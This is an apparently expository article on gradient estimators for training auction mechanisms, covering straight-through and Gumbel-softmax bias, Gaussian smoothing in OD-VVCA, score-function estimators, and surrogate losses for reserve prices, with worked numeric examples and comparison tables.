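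REDGE, by Gourevitch and colleagues, starts from random Gaussian noise and turns it into a choice in several small steps, each involving a softmax, then differentiates through all the steps. With one step it reduces to the plain straight-through estimator, and a variant reduces to ReinMax. In their tests it matched or beat the earlier gradient-based methods. It still has the usual trade-off, since its gradients become uninformative as the relaxed choice gets close to a discrete one.

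### Does a low temperature remove the bias?

Published accounts disagree about whether the Gumbel-softmax version gives biased gradients at low temperatures. Vilar and Saiz write that the gradients are effectively unbiased there and that the remaining problem is variance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, a paper on image generators, argue that the bias does not vanish even as the temperature goes to zero, unless the network is certain of its choice. Their evidence is an upper bound on the bias, and an upper bound alone cannot show that a bias exists.

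With a single buyer and a very low temperature, the backward softmax is flat except when the two noisy scores nearly tie. Near a tie, each option is equally likely to win, so half of the gradient comes from the slope at a sale and half from the slope at a refusal, the same average that ReinMax uses. As the temperature falls, the bias therefore vanishes for x and x², but for x³ the estimate approaches 0.24 instead of 0.16. Vilar and Saiz may have seen so little bias because they fitted most of their models by minimizing squared errors, which are quadratic.

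They also needed very different temperatures for different problems, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a genetic oscillator to between 2 and 0.2 for the digit network. The digit network was their largest test and their best evidence that the method works at scale, but they used a smooth relaxation in the forward pass for the first 16 of its 80 epochs, because a change of one molecule was too coarse to lower the loss at the start of training.

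Zhu and colleagues sample discrete choices for their main training loss, which needs no gradient through the choice. Their additional losses do need one, so for these they use the probability-weighted average of the options, and they show that the resulting error in the loss is at most proportional to the variance of the choice. This error is small when one option has a probability close to 1, as is usually the case with their generator. A sharp softmax over a menu also gives one option a probability close to 1 for most buyers, but not for those near a boundary between options, who matter most to the revenue gradient.

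### An update in the wrong direction

A biased gradient may point roughly the right way, or it may point the opposite way, as in a small example that Le and Ngo (2026) give in *AAC*. They study route planning, where a program speeds up its search by storing distances to a few landmarks. For two places u and t, the difference between their distances to a landmark is never more than the distance between them, so the program uses this difference as a lower bound on that distance. A higher bound makes the search faster.

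The example is a network of four nodes: u, t and two landmarks. The distance from u to t is 2. Landmark 1 is 3 away from u and 1 from t, so it gives a bound of 2, which is the best possible. Landmark 2 is 1 away from u and 2 from t and gives a bound of 1. Training puts a weight p on landmark 1 and 1 − p on landmark 2. The signed differences are 2 and −1, so the relaxed bound is

|2p − (1 − p)| = |3p − 1|.

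At p = 0.4 this has a slope of +3, so training should raise p. But the exact choice is landmark 2, which has the larger weight. Its signed difference is −1, where the absolute value has a slope of −1. The straight-through update multiplies that slope by 3, the rate at which the signed difference changes with p, and gets −3, so training lowers p and moves away from the better landmark.

The update is −3 for every p below 1/2 and +3 for every p above it, so training reinforces whichever landmark is already ahead. Le and Ngo also prove that no continuous function that agrees with the bounds of the two landmarks has this update as its slope. Such a function would have to rise by 1 as p goes from 0 to 1, but the updates over that range add up to zero.

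Drawing the landmark at random does not fix this. The plain estimator then has mean 3(2p − 1), which is −0.6 at p = 0.4, while the slope of the expected bound is +1. ReinMax's second-order correction averages the slopes −3 and +3 to zero at every p, which removes the wrong sign but leaves training with no signal.

Le and Ngo also compared training methods on 19 combinations of network and memory budget, mostly with real road maps. The straight-through method used Gumbel noise and a temperature that fell from 1 to 0.1. Its landmarks gave an average bound equal to 95.1 percent of a simple greedy algorithm's. SIMPLE, another gradient estimator for picking subsets, reached 96.7 percent, and a method with exact gradients reached 99.5 percent. Landmarks chosen only to be far apart, without training, reached 98.8 percent. In all 19 cases, searches with the straight-through landmarks examined more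 nodes than searches with the untrained landmarks.

Le and Ngo prove that the best relaxed solution is no better than the best discrete one, so the relaxation is not the cause. The gradient may not be the only cause, because the straight-through method can also waste memory by picking the same landmark twice, and the methods differ in how they sample and round.

Economists also need to know whether they can trust gradients of simulations in which people make discrete choices, such as which firm to join. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) checks such gradients against finite differences, computed by changing a parameter slightly and rerunning the simulation. It finds that the gradients can fail, particularly when the simulation is far from one in which each agent responds only to averages. An auction designer could run the same check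 with little computation. On [0,2], it would show that raising the price from 0.67 to 0.77 increases revenue, although training with the straight-through gradient would stop at 0.67.

### Why auction networks rarely use it

Straight-through gradients are standard elsewhere in machine learning, but auction designers seem to have used them rarely, if at all, to learn auction rules. RochetNet, AMenuNet and *DiffAuction* use softmax weights in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, and RegretNet and its successors keep fractional allocations.

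Some advertising papers come close to this method but smooth the forward pass. Jeunen and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the scores of ads, then use a smoothed sort. *Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (2025) uses a Gumbel-softmax on the bidder's side to decide how far to bid below an ad slot's value. Its network builds the discount from a series of discrete steps. It passes forward the weighted average of the possible steps rather than the single best one, partly to reduce the effect of early mistakes on later steps.

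Other designers get exact allocations in a different way. *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (2025) computes fractional slot assignments much as RegretNet does for unit-demand bidders, then uses Birkhoff's theorem to extract the most probable real assignment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that rounding leaves a gap between the rounded allocation and the best one. Their network, JTransNet, has a module that produces deterministic allocations, and they say this module would fit other auction networks with minor changes. A straight-through estimator has the same appeal, because the network would learn from the assignments the seller will use.

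The structure of auctions probably explains much of the neglect. Straight-through estimators are most useful when f takes so much computation that the program can evaluate only one option. In a menu, the revenue from each option is its price. In an AMA, the program has already computed the welfare of every candidate allocation, and the payments follow from these numbers. The softmax gradient therefore takes little more computation than the straight-through one, and it has no sampling noise. A deterministic forward pass changes the result only slightly once κ is reasonably high, as the posted-price example shows.

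Networks like RegretNet and the one in *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020) face a different obstacle, because they charge each bidder a share of the value of a fractional allocation. Smooth allocations let the network adjust probabilities and payments together in small steps, but an exact allocation jumps at a threshold bid, and the payment has to match that threshold. Suppose the allocation network sells to bids above 0.50 and the payment network charges the winner 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.49 would then gain 0.04 by overbidding. To remove this incentive, the payment network would have to charge exactly the allocation network's threshold for every combination of rival bids.

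The search for profitable misreports also differentiates through the allocation rule. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.6 wins with any bid of at least 0.5 and pays that bid. Bidding 0.6 gains the buyer nothing, while the best misreport, 0.5, gains 0.1. A straight-through gradient with a constant derivative of 1 pulls losing bids up and winning bids down. But with a step size of 0.1, the search overshoots the threshold and climbs back slowly, so it spends roughly six steps in seven on losing bids. If it stops on a losing bid, the measured gain is zero and training doesn't penalize the regret. Keeping the best bid found during the search would fix this error.

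The strongest case for an exact forward pass is probably in advertising auctions where an ad's value depends on the ads around it. *NGA* first trains a network, the evaluator, to predict clicks and purchases from lists of ads that users saw. The evaluator's revenue prediction for a blend of several lists could be badly wrong, because the training data contain nothing like it. A straight-through estimator would avoid this by giving the evaluator only discrete lists, but the gradient would still come from the evaluator's slopes between lists, which the data do not constrain. *NGA* avoids both problems by using a policy gradient. It generates a discrete list, credits each ad with its marginal contribution to the platform's revenue, and makes ads with large contributions more likely to be chosen.

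## Exact rule with randomly perturbed parameters

*NGA*'s policy gradient never differentiates the allocation decision, because it learns from how well whole lists of ads perform. A designer can train the auction's own parameters in the same way. The program shifts the prices or boosts by small random amounts, runs the exact rule with the shifted values, and moves the parameters towards the shifts that raised revenue. This is a zeroth-order method, which uses only function values. It needs no softmax or substituted derivative, and the seller could have earned every revenue figure it computes.

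### When a discrete rule loses nothing

An exact rule over whole items excludes lotteries. Duan and colleagues accept this because deterministic allocations are easier to explain and run, which is partly why they are so common in online advertising. The seller may lose some revenue without lotteries. For Pavlov's unit-demand buyer, the coin toss added about 1 percent.

In other auctions, lotteries do not increase revenue. Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, prove that when the bidders' values are all uniform on [c, c+1] and c is at least 91/15 (about 6.07), a deterministic affine maximizer earns as much as any truthful and individually rational auction, including randomized ones. They also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

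When the values lie between 10 and 11, the optimal auction splits the items if each bidder's value for a different item exceeds the rival's by more than 1/3. Otherwise the bidder with the higher total value gets both items, or the seller keeps them if neither total exceeds about 20.05. Expected revenue is about 20.786. The theorem does not cover values uniform on [0,1], the usual benchmark.

### A gradient from revenue alone

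Let R(θ) be the revenue at parameters θ, and let ε be a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per parameter. Gaussian smoothing replaces R(θ) with its average over nearby parameters,

R_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)],

where σ sets the size of the noise. This average has a gradient even where R jumps. To see why, write u = θ + σε for the perturbed parameters. The average is then an integral of R(u) times a normal density centred on θ. Since θ appears only in the density, the designer can differentiate the density and leave R alone. The derivative of the density with respect to its centre is the density times (u − θ)/σ², or ε/σ, so

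∇R_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)·ε] / σ.

Because ε averages zero, subtracting a constant from R leaves the result unchanged. The usual choice is the revenue at the unperturbed parameters:

∇R_σ(θ) = E[(R(θ + σε) − R(θ))·ε] / σ.

The subtraction does not affect the bias, but it removes a lot of noise when the constant is close to the function's value, as *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) shows. With a posted price of 1/2, σ = 0.01 and a batch so large that it gives expected revenue exactly, a single draw without the subtraction has a standard deviation of about 25, because it multiplies a revenue of 0.25 by ε/0.01. The subtraction reduces this to about 0.04. The program can also compare the opposite perturbations θ + σε and θ − σε. *TerMeZO* (2026), on fine-tuning language models whose weights take only three values, proves that this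 symmetric version is also unbiased for the smoothed objective.

For the posted price with uniform values, smoothed revenue is

E[(p + σε)(1 − p − σε)] = p − p² − σ²,

as long as the price is far enough from 0 and 1 that the noise rarely crosses them. The derivative is 1 − 2p, as it is without smoothing, and the best price is still 1/2. Only the value falls, from 0.25 to 0.24 if σ is 0.1.

An example with two buyers shows where the boundary term comes from. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the perturbation raises it to 0.55, so ε is 0.5. A buyer with value 0.90 pays 0.05 more, which adds 0.25 to the gradient estimate. A buyer with value 0.52 stops buying, so revenue falls by 0.50, which adds −2.5. The per-sample derivative is 1 for both buyers.

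Uniform values again make the method look slightly better than it is, because their revenue curve is a parabola and smoothing doesn't move a parabola's peak. If values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, expected revenue is p·e^(−p) and the best price is 1, but smoothing moves the peak to 1 + σ². With σ = 0.1, the seller would charge 1.01 and lose less than 0.01 percent of revenue.

### How much noise to add

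A smaller σ reduces this error but makes the estimates noisier. At a price of 1/2, an estimate from one buyer and one draw has a variance of about 0.4/σ, because few buyers change their decision but each one who does contributes a large number. *From Cursed to Competitive* (2026) notes that averaging over t independent draws divides the bound on the variance by t.

If σ is very small, the perturbation may not change the program's output at all. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) measured this on a network with weights rounded to 8 bits. Perturbations of size 10⁻⁵ left the loss identical in 99.5 percent of the pairs compared, while perturbations of size 10⁻³ did so in 0.04 percent.

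The noise can also shrink during training, but not too fast. Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues (2025) prove convergence for noisy objectives with bounded jumps in *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes*. The best-known earlier analysis, from 2017, did not cover such objectives. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/n after n steps, their condition requires σ to fall more slowly than n^(−1/4), so σ could shrink by a factor of at most about 7 over 2,000 steps. They prove that the gradient of the smoothed objective approaches zero, which doesn't rule out a poor local optimum.

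### Boosts for bidders and bundles

OD-VVCA, Duan and colleagues' method, applies Gaussian smoothing to a family of AMAs called virtual valuations combinatorial auctions (VVCAs). An ordinary AMA has a separate boost for every allocation. In a VVCA, the boost for an allocation is the sum of one term per bidder, which depends only on the bundle that the bidder gets:

λ(A) = λ₁(A₁) + … + λₙ(Aₙ).

With five bidders and ten items, this reduces the number of boosts from more than 60 million to 5,120. The auction can still be optimal, as in Okada and Mikami's auction, which is a VVCA with equal weights. There, each bidder's boost is half the minimum total if the bidder gets nothing, the negative of that amount if it gets both items, and −1/6 if it gets one.

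The program must still find the winning allocation among all the possible ones. Duan and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the answer up one bidder at a time. Let M(i, S) be the highest weighted welfare plus boosts from dividing the bundle S among the first i bidders. Then

M(1, S) = w₁v₁(S) + λ₁(S)

M(i, S) = max over B ⊆ S of [ M(i−1, S∖B) + wᵢvᵢ(B) + λᵢ(B) ].

The second line tries every bundle B for bidder i and leaves the rest of S to the earlier bidders. After the last bidder, the program picks the best S, leaves the other items unsold, and traces the choices back to find who gets what. Each new bidder requires 3^m comparisons for m items, because an item can be in B, in S but not B, or outside S. For five bidders and ten items, that is about 236,000 comparisons instead of 60 million. A graphics processor can run them in parallel for a whole batch of valuation profiles.

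Suppose bidder 1 values two items at 0.7 and 0.4, bidder 2 values them at 0.4 and 0.6, and the auction adds a boost of 0.4 to the score of any allocation that gives both items to one bidder. Giving both to bidder 1 scores 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5, and giving both to bidder 2 scores 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4. The better split scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so bidder 1 wins both. Under the payment formula, bidder 1 pays 1.0 and bidder 2 pays nothing. Without the boost, the auction would split the items and earn 0.4 from each bidder, for a total of 0.8.

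### Differentiating one part and smoothing the other

Duan and colleagues' split of revenue separates the bidders' value for the winning allocation, Z, from a continuous remainder, F:

F = Σᵢ (1/wᵢ)·[ highest score without bidder i's values − highest score with everyone ].

Only F has a usable gradient. In the example, the two parts change with the boost for getting both items as follows.

| Boost | Winner | Z | F | Revenue |
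|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one item each | 1.3 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | one item each | 1.3 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.19 | one item each | 1.3 | −0.12 | 1.18 |
| 0.21 | bidder 1 gets both | 1.1 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | bidder 1 gets both | 1.1 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

The best boost for this pair of bidders is just below 0.2. A program that follows F raises the boost to 0.2, and nothing in F then lowers it, because the drop in revenue is entirely in Z.

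For the posted price, differentiating F alone gives the naive gradient, 1 − p. Following this gradient raised the price until almost nobody bought. After smoothing, the average of Z is (1 − p² − σ²)/2, and its derivative with respect to p is −p, the term missing from the naive gradient.

OD-VVCA therefore differentiates F directly and applies Gaussian smoothing only to Z. For each random direction, it perturbs all the boosts and the logarithms of the weights at once and recomputes Z. Perturbing the logarithms keeps the weights positive.

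The split also saves computation. Computing revenue for n bidders takes n + 1 runs of the dynamic program, one with all bidders' values and n that each leave out one bidder's values. Computing Z takes one run. Smoothing repeats these runs for every random direction, so with 30 bidders and eight directions, smoothing Z instead of total revenue reduces the extra runs in each training step from 248 per valuation profile to eight.

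Eight directions are very few for more than 5,000 parameters. If Z were linear over the range of the noise, the estimated gradient would be nearly perpendicular to the true one, with a cosine of about 0.04. However, the errors of successive steps tend to cancel, and the gradient of F has no such noise. Duan and colleagues train for 2,000 steps, mostly with σ = 0.01 and batches of 1,024 or 2,048 profiles. They start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, where all the weights are 1 and all the boosts are 0.

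### Results with and without the smoothed part

Duan and colleagues also trained with F alone, using the same settings, to find out what the smoothing contributes. They also compared against BBBVVCA, an older algorithm that holds the winning allocations fixed while differentiating. In the asymmetric uniform settings, bidder i's values are uniform on [0, i], so the last bidder is usually the strongest. The bidders' distributions also differ in the lognormal setting.

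| Setting | Winners held fixed | F alone | F and smoothed Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders, 10 items, asymmetric uniform | 10.51 | 11.81 | 12.55 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items, asymmetric uniform | 22.45 | 23.15 | 24.43 |
| 30 bidders, 5 items, asymmetric uniform | 107.56 | 107.89 | 108.28 |
| 10 bidders, 5 items, lognormal | 7.49 | 7.27 | 7.59 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items, uniform on [0,1] | 0.778 | 0.784 | 0.828 |
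| 5 bidders, 10 items, uniform on [0,1] | 6.977 | 6.990 | 6.985 |
| 10 bidders, 5 items, uniform on [0,1] | 4.104 | 4.111 | 4.083 |

Smoothing Z raised revenue in every asymmetric setting tested, by 0.4 to 7.7 percent, with a gain of about 6 percent in the first setting in the table. The training curves for five bidders with asymmetric uniform values show that revenue fell significantly when the program used F alone or held the winners fixed, much as it did for the posted price. A seller facing unequal bidders gains by favouring the weak ones, because this pushes the strong ones to pay more. But it sometimes gives an item to a bidder who values it less, and only Z includes that loss.

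In theory, holding the winners fixed gives the same derivative as F, because Z does not change while the winners stay the same. The gap between those two columns must therefore come from other differences between the algorithms. BBBVVCA minimizes the revenue lost on each bidder and bundle, and Duan and colleagues ran it for 4,000 steps instead of 2,000.

In the large auctions with equally strong bidders, F alone did as well as the full method or slightly better, by up to 0.7 percent. These gaps may be chance, since the standard deviation between runs of the full method was as high as just under 1 percent. With ten bidders and five items, the starting point, VCG, already earns 4.089, and the full method ended slightly below that. Competition sets the prices there and leaves little to gain, so adding noise to the gradient does some harm and has hardly any benefit.

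With two bidders and two items, however, OD-VVCA earns 0.828, less than the 0.833 from selling the items separately with Myerson's auction. Those separate auctions are themselves a VVCA, in which each item a bidder wins carries a boost of −1/2 that acts as a minimum price. OD-VVCA could therefore have represented them, but training did not find them or anything better, even with only a handful of parameters. Evidently, an unbiased gradient of smoothed revenue doesn't guarantee a good optimum.

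### Small and large auctions

Duan and colleagues also compared OD-VVCA with the lottery AMA and AMenuNet, which learn a short menu of allocations through a softmax.

| Setting | Ways to assign whole items | Lottery AMA | AMenuNet | OD-VVCA | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items, uniform on [0,1] | 9 | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.828 | 0.668 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items, lognormal | 243 | 5.70 | 5.65 | 5.67 | 3.87 |
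| 3 bidders, 10 items, asymmetric uniform | 1 million | 11.98 | 12.34 | 12.55 | 8.91 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items, asymmetric uniform | 60 million | 21.41 | 21.79 | 24.43 | 20.16 |
| 30 bidders, 5 items, asymmetric uniform | 29 million | 74.13 | 88.24 | 108.28 | 105.43 |

The methods with a softmax did better in the smallest auction, and OD-VVCA did better in the large ones. With 30 bidders, OD-VVCA earned 23 percent more than AMenuNet, but VCG, which involves no learning, also earned 19 percent more than AMenuNet. This suggests that the main problem was AMenuNet's menus, which held at most 4,096 allocations, while the dynamic program searches all 29 million. The comparison is stronger evidence for searching every allocation than for any particular gradient. The ablation is better evidence for the smoothing, because it changes only the smoothing.

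Searching every allocation limits how many items the method can handle. Training took nine hours for five bidders and ten items, about as long as the lottery AMA and more than twice as long as AMenuNet. With 20 items, each additional bidder would require 3.5 billion comparisons per valuation profile, up from 59,000 with ten.

Zeroth-order training also gets harder as the number of parameters grows, which may be a reason to adjust boosts directly instead of training a large network to produce them. Le's PolyStep tests structured sets of directions instead of independent random ones. A network of hard-threshold neurons trained with PolyStep recognized handwritten digits with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for the best other gradient-free method. But the number of evaluations needed for a fresh step grows in proportion to the number of dimensions searched, and a network with 4.2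 million parameters, trained from scratch, barely did better than guessing.

### Noise in the choice: the score function

The program can also randomize the choice itself, as *NGA* does. Suppose it picks outcome y with probability π(y), which depends on the parameters θ, and then observes the revenue f(y). The derivative of π is π times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∇E[f(Y)] = Σ f(y)·∇π(y) = E[ f(Y)·∇log π(Y) ].

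Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, which is unrelated to the scores of menu options. The score-function estimator, which machine learning researchers often call REINFORCE, is unbiased and works with any f, including revenue under an exact rule. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) surveys this estimator and its alternatives.

*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) shows that Gaussian smoothing is a special case. If the random outcome is the perturbed parameter vector, drawn from a normal distribution centred on θ, then ∇log π is ε/σ, which gives the earlier formula.

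The drawback is high variance. Suppose the program makes a sale with probability x, and a sale earns 1. Expected revenue is x, so its derivative with respect to x is 1. The estimator gives 1/x after a sale and 0 otherwise. This is correct on average, but its variance is (1 − x)/x, which is 99 at x = 0.01.

MIRT, Elahi and colleagues' method for choosing whole feeds, reduces this noise by subtracting the average reward of other lists. During training, it also forces many of the feeds in a list to start with different items, so that the list includes feeds the transformer would rarely draw by itself. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), designers of sequential combinatorial auctions avoided the estimator because of its variance and used a softmax instead.

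### Noise in the scores: perturbed optimizers

Berthet and colleagues add the noise to the scores of the options. The program runs an exact solver on the noisy scores several times and averages the winners. With Gumbel noise and a simple list of options, this average is the softmax. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the score vector s, the average winner has the derivative

E[ y*(s + σZ)·Zᵀ ] / σ,

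where y* is the solver's choice and Z is standard normal noise. The solver can be a black box, such as a sorting routine or a shortest-path algorithm. The method therefore suits auctions with too many allocations to list. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, extend such methods to noise distributions without a smooth density.

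For the posted price, noise in the buyer's surplus turns the sharp threshold into an S-shaped purchase probability, as a softmax does. Away from the ends of the interval, smoothed revenue is exactly p − p². The σ² loss disappears because the noise affects whether the buyer buys but not the price they pay.

OD-VVCA is closely related to this method. Boosts are part of the scores, so adding noise to the boosts adds noise to the scores, and Z is linear in the winning allocation. If the weights stay fixed, Duan and colleagues' gradient for Z is therefore the derivative of a perturbed optimizer, multiplied by the bidders' values.

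### One evaluation per gradient

Sornwanee (2026), in *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective*, looks for gradients with less variance when evaluating the objective is resource-intensive. The objective depends on independent yes-or-no decisions, where decision i is "yes" with probability xᵢ. The goal is an unbiased gradient of the expected objective from a single evaluation.

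The objective jumps when a decision flips. Sornwanee removes the jump by multiplying the objective by a factor that is zero at that point. The factor also depends smoothly on xᵢ and has the right average, so differentiating the product gives an unbiased gradient.

The simplest version tosses a fair coin for each decision, whatever the value of x. For one decision and an objective Q, it computes either 2xQ(1) or 2(1 − x)Q(0), which average to the correct expected value, xQ(1) + (1 − x)Q(0). Their derivatives with respect to x are 2Q(1) and −2Q(0), which average to Q(1) − Q(0). In the example where a sale earns 1, the gradient estimate is 2 or 0, with variance 1 for every x. This variance is much lower than the score function's when sales are rare, but higher when x is above 1/2.

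With many decisions, the factors multiply. If every xᵢ is close to 0 or 1, each factor is close to 2 or 0, so most samples contribute nearly nothing and a rare one contributes a very large amount. The coin-toss version may therefore become very noisy as training approaches a definite answer.

Sornwanee tested three versions on a problem with 30 decisions, whose objective depends only on how many are "yes". The score-function method tended to get stuck at a value of 3, while the new ones reached the maximum of 18. The test is rather easy for them, though, because the objective equals 18 whenever 12 to 18 decisions are "yes", which happens about 80 percent of the time if every decision is a coin toss. An auction would also need a way to handle decisions that depend on each other, because giving an item to one bidder means refusing it to everyone else.

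## How far smoothed revenue strays from revenue at sale

Training on a softmax, or on revenue averaged over random perturbations, maximizes a substitute for the revenue the seller will collect, and the two need not have the same maximum. No convex substitute is guaranteed to have the same maximum as the seller's revenue.

### Why a convex surrogate fails for a reserve price

*Learning Algorithms for Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2013) studies a seller who sets a minimum price, called a reserve, in second-price auctions for advertising space. The seller earns the second-highest bid if the reserve is below it, the reserve if it lies between the two highest bids, and nothing if it is above both. The seller wants to use a log of past auctions to learn a function that sets the reserve from features of the ad slot and the user. Revenue from one auction drops abruptly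 to zero when the reserve passes the highest bid, and total revenue over many auctions can have exponentially many local maxima.

Machine learning usually replaces such an objective with a convex surrogate loss, because every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. The surrogate is calibrated if, for every distribution of bids, at least one price that minimizes it also maximizes revenue. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that any bounded, calibrated convex surrogate is constant in the price, and so useless for choosing one. Their proof needs only the case where the second bid is zero, in which the auction reduces to a posted price.

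Suppose half the buyers value the item at 0.5 and half at 1. A price of 0.5 sells to everyone and a price of 1 sells to half, so both earn 0.5 per buyer, while a price of 0.75 earns only 0.375. With slightly more low-value buyers, the best price is 0.5, and with slightly fewer, it is 1. The minimum of a calibrated surrogate has to switch at the same point, so at an even split both prices must minimize it. If the surrogate is convex, every price between them then minimizes it too, including 0.75, even though that price earns less.

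For any two values a < b, the two prices tie when a share (b − a)/b of buyers has the lower value. Write L′(p; v) for the slope of the surrogate at price p for a buyer with value v. Flatness just below the price b then requires

(b − a)·L′(b; a) + a·L′(b; b) = 0.

As a approaches b, the first term vanishes, so L′(b; b) must be zero. The surrogate is therefore flat where the price equals the buyer's value, which is where revenue drops. The equation then requires L′(b; a) to be zero for every buyer whose value is below the price. The same reasoning at the price a covers buyers with higher values, so the surrogate is flat everywhere. (The printed proof swaps the two cases when stating which price is best, but the conclusion holds.) Mohri and Muñoz Medina also show that, under mild conditions, a sequence of convex surrogates that becomes calibrated in the limit converges to a constant, so gradually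 refining a convex surrogate doesn't help either.

The lost revenue can be large. In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's experiments, the convex surrogate equals the true revenue for prices up to a fraction 1 − α of the highest bid. It then falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the price equals the bid and turning negative above it. For a single buyer with values uniform on [0,1], the expected surrogate is highest at a price of α(1 − α), which never exceeds 1/4. At that price the seller earns at most 0.1875, whatever α is, compared with 0.25 at the best price. In simulations with 20 random features, the surrogate set reserves too low and its revenue fell as the training sample grew, presumably because more data brought the program closer to the wrong optimum.

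### A ramp in place of the drop

Their own surrogate is not convex. It matches true revenue for prices up to the highest bid, then falls steeply to zero at 1 + γ times that bid. If γ is 0.1 and a buyer values the item at 0.5, the surrogate assigns revenue of 0.25 to a price of 0.525, although the buyer would refuse that price.

The pricing rule that maximizes this surrogate earns within γM of the best rule of the same kind, where M is the highest possible bid. The surrogate overstates revenue only in auctions on the ramp, and its best rule cannot put many auctions there. If it did, lowering all prices by 1 percent would raise the surrogate, which would gain 1/γ times the price cut on each ramp auction and lose only the cut on each real sale. At the optimum, the prices on the ramp therefore add up to at most γ times the revenue from real sales. This argument works for any distribution of bids,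 including one in which all buyers have the same value.

For uniform values and γ = 0.1, the surrogate's best posted price is 0.524, which loses 0.0006 of revenue, far less than the 0.1 that the guarantee allows. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) points out that a smaller γ reduces the bias but makes the ramp steeper, with slope 1/γ. Steeper ramps need more data, so γ can't be arbitrarily small. In Mohri and Muñoz Medina's guarantee for N recorded auctions, γ shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/4).

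The ramp also leaves many local optima. Mohri and Muñoz Medina use a method for differences of convex functions, which finds only a local optimum, and then search exactly along the direction it found. In their noiseless simulation, this beat the convex surrogate, a regression on the highest bid, and the best single reserve. Nedelec and colleagues report that a later method, which smooths revenue with Gaussian noise in the reserve, did significantly better than this one. A seller who needs only one reserve for all auctions can skip the surrogate. The best reserve on a sample is one of the observed highest bids, and sorting the bids finds it quickly.

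### What this means for softmax

Softmax revenue is outside the theorem because its negative is not convex. As the price rises, smoothed revenue from one buyer climbs almost to the buyer's value, falls steeply and then levels off near zero. Non-convexity doesn't guarantee calibration, though, and maximizing softmax revenue with a low κ sets the posted price too high.

A sharp softmax also reproduces the peaks and valleys of the real objective. Hertrich, Tao and Végh (2023), in *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design*, give an example with one buyer and one price. The buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.483 or between 0.817 and 1, and never in between. Revenue peaks at 0.167 for a price of 1/3, falls to 0.133, and peaks again at 0.225 for a price of 0.817. Gradient ascent that starts from a low price stops at the lower peak and loses a quarter of the revenue. Smoothing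 is not to blame for this loss, since exact revenue has the same two peaks. (Their main theorems concern mode connectivity, the conditions under which larger menus avoid such traps.)

### Three gaps

Smoothed revenue can differ from real revenue in three ways. The value gap is the difference between the smoothed and real revenue of one fixed auction. The location gap is the distance between the parameters that maximize smoothed revenue and those that maximize real revenue. The revenue loss is the only one of the three that measures money the seller loses, by running the auction that maximizes smoothed revenue instead of the one that maximizes real revenue.

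For a posted price trained through a softmax, the gaps are:

| Buyers' values | κ | Value gap at the trained price | Location gap | Revenue loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform on [0,1] | 2 | +0.150 | +0.329 | 0.108 |
| uniform on [0,1] | 4 | +0.012 | +0.082 | 0.007 |
| uniform on [0,1] | 10 | +0.00002 | +0.003 | 0.00001 |
| density 2v on [0,1] | 20 | −0.005 | −0.002 | 0.00001 |
| all equal to 1 | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0.007 |

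A plus sign means the softmax overstates revenue or sets the price too high. The errors have the opposite sign when higher values are more common, as with the density 2v.

A value gap doesn't always cause a loss. With uniform values, Gaussian noise in the price lowers average revenue by the same amount at every price, so the best price doesn't change. The softmax has no value gap at a price of 1/2, but its best price isn't 1/2. We therefore learn little about the loss by comparing smoothed revenue with exact revenue for a single auction.

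A limit on the value gap that holds for every auction is more useful. If smoothed revenue never differs from revenue at sale by more than g, it overstates the revenue of the auction it ranks highest by at most g and understates the revenue of the truly best auction by at most g. Choosing the first auction over the second therefore loses at most 2g in revenue at sale.

The loss is often much smaller than this because revenue is nearly flat around its peak. For uniform values, a price that differs from the optimum by e loses exactly e² in revenue. Nedelec and colleagues describe a roughly quadratic peak as a typical assumption in the theory of price learning. If the density is smooth and the location gap shrinks like 1/κ², the loss shrinks like 1/κ⁴, so doubling κ divides the loss by 16.

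For menus, the location gap is hard to define. Two networks can have very different parameters but sell in the same way, because their menus list the same options in different orders or include options nobody buys. Comparing the auctions by revenue avoids this problem.

### A bound for menus

Hertrich and colleagues bound the value gap of RochetNet. They scale values so that a buyer's values for all m items add up to at most 1, and assume that the density of valuations is at most X. For a menu of K options plus the null option, smoothed and exact revenue then differ by at most

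(K+1)/κ · [(mX + 1 + X/κ)·ln(κ/X) + X].

The proof bounds the contribution of each option k separately. An option can raise smoothed revenue above revenue at sale only if it costs more than the option the buyer would choose. It then adds at most the difference in price times its softmax weight. If its score is d below the chosen option's, that weight is at most e^(−κd).

Hertrich and colleagues split the valuations at a cutoff s. Where d is above s, the weight is at most e^(−κs), which is tiny if κs is large. Where d is below s, the two options nearly tie and the weight may be substantial, so the proof has to limit the extra price. From the definition of the scores,

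extra price = d + v·(αₖ − α_winner).

The first part is at most s. The second is the value of whatever option k contains beyond the winner.

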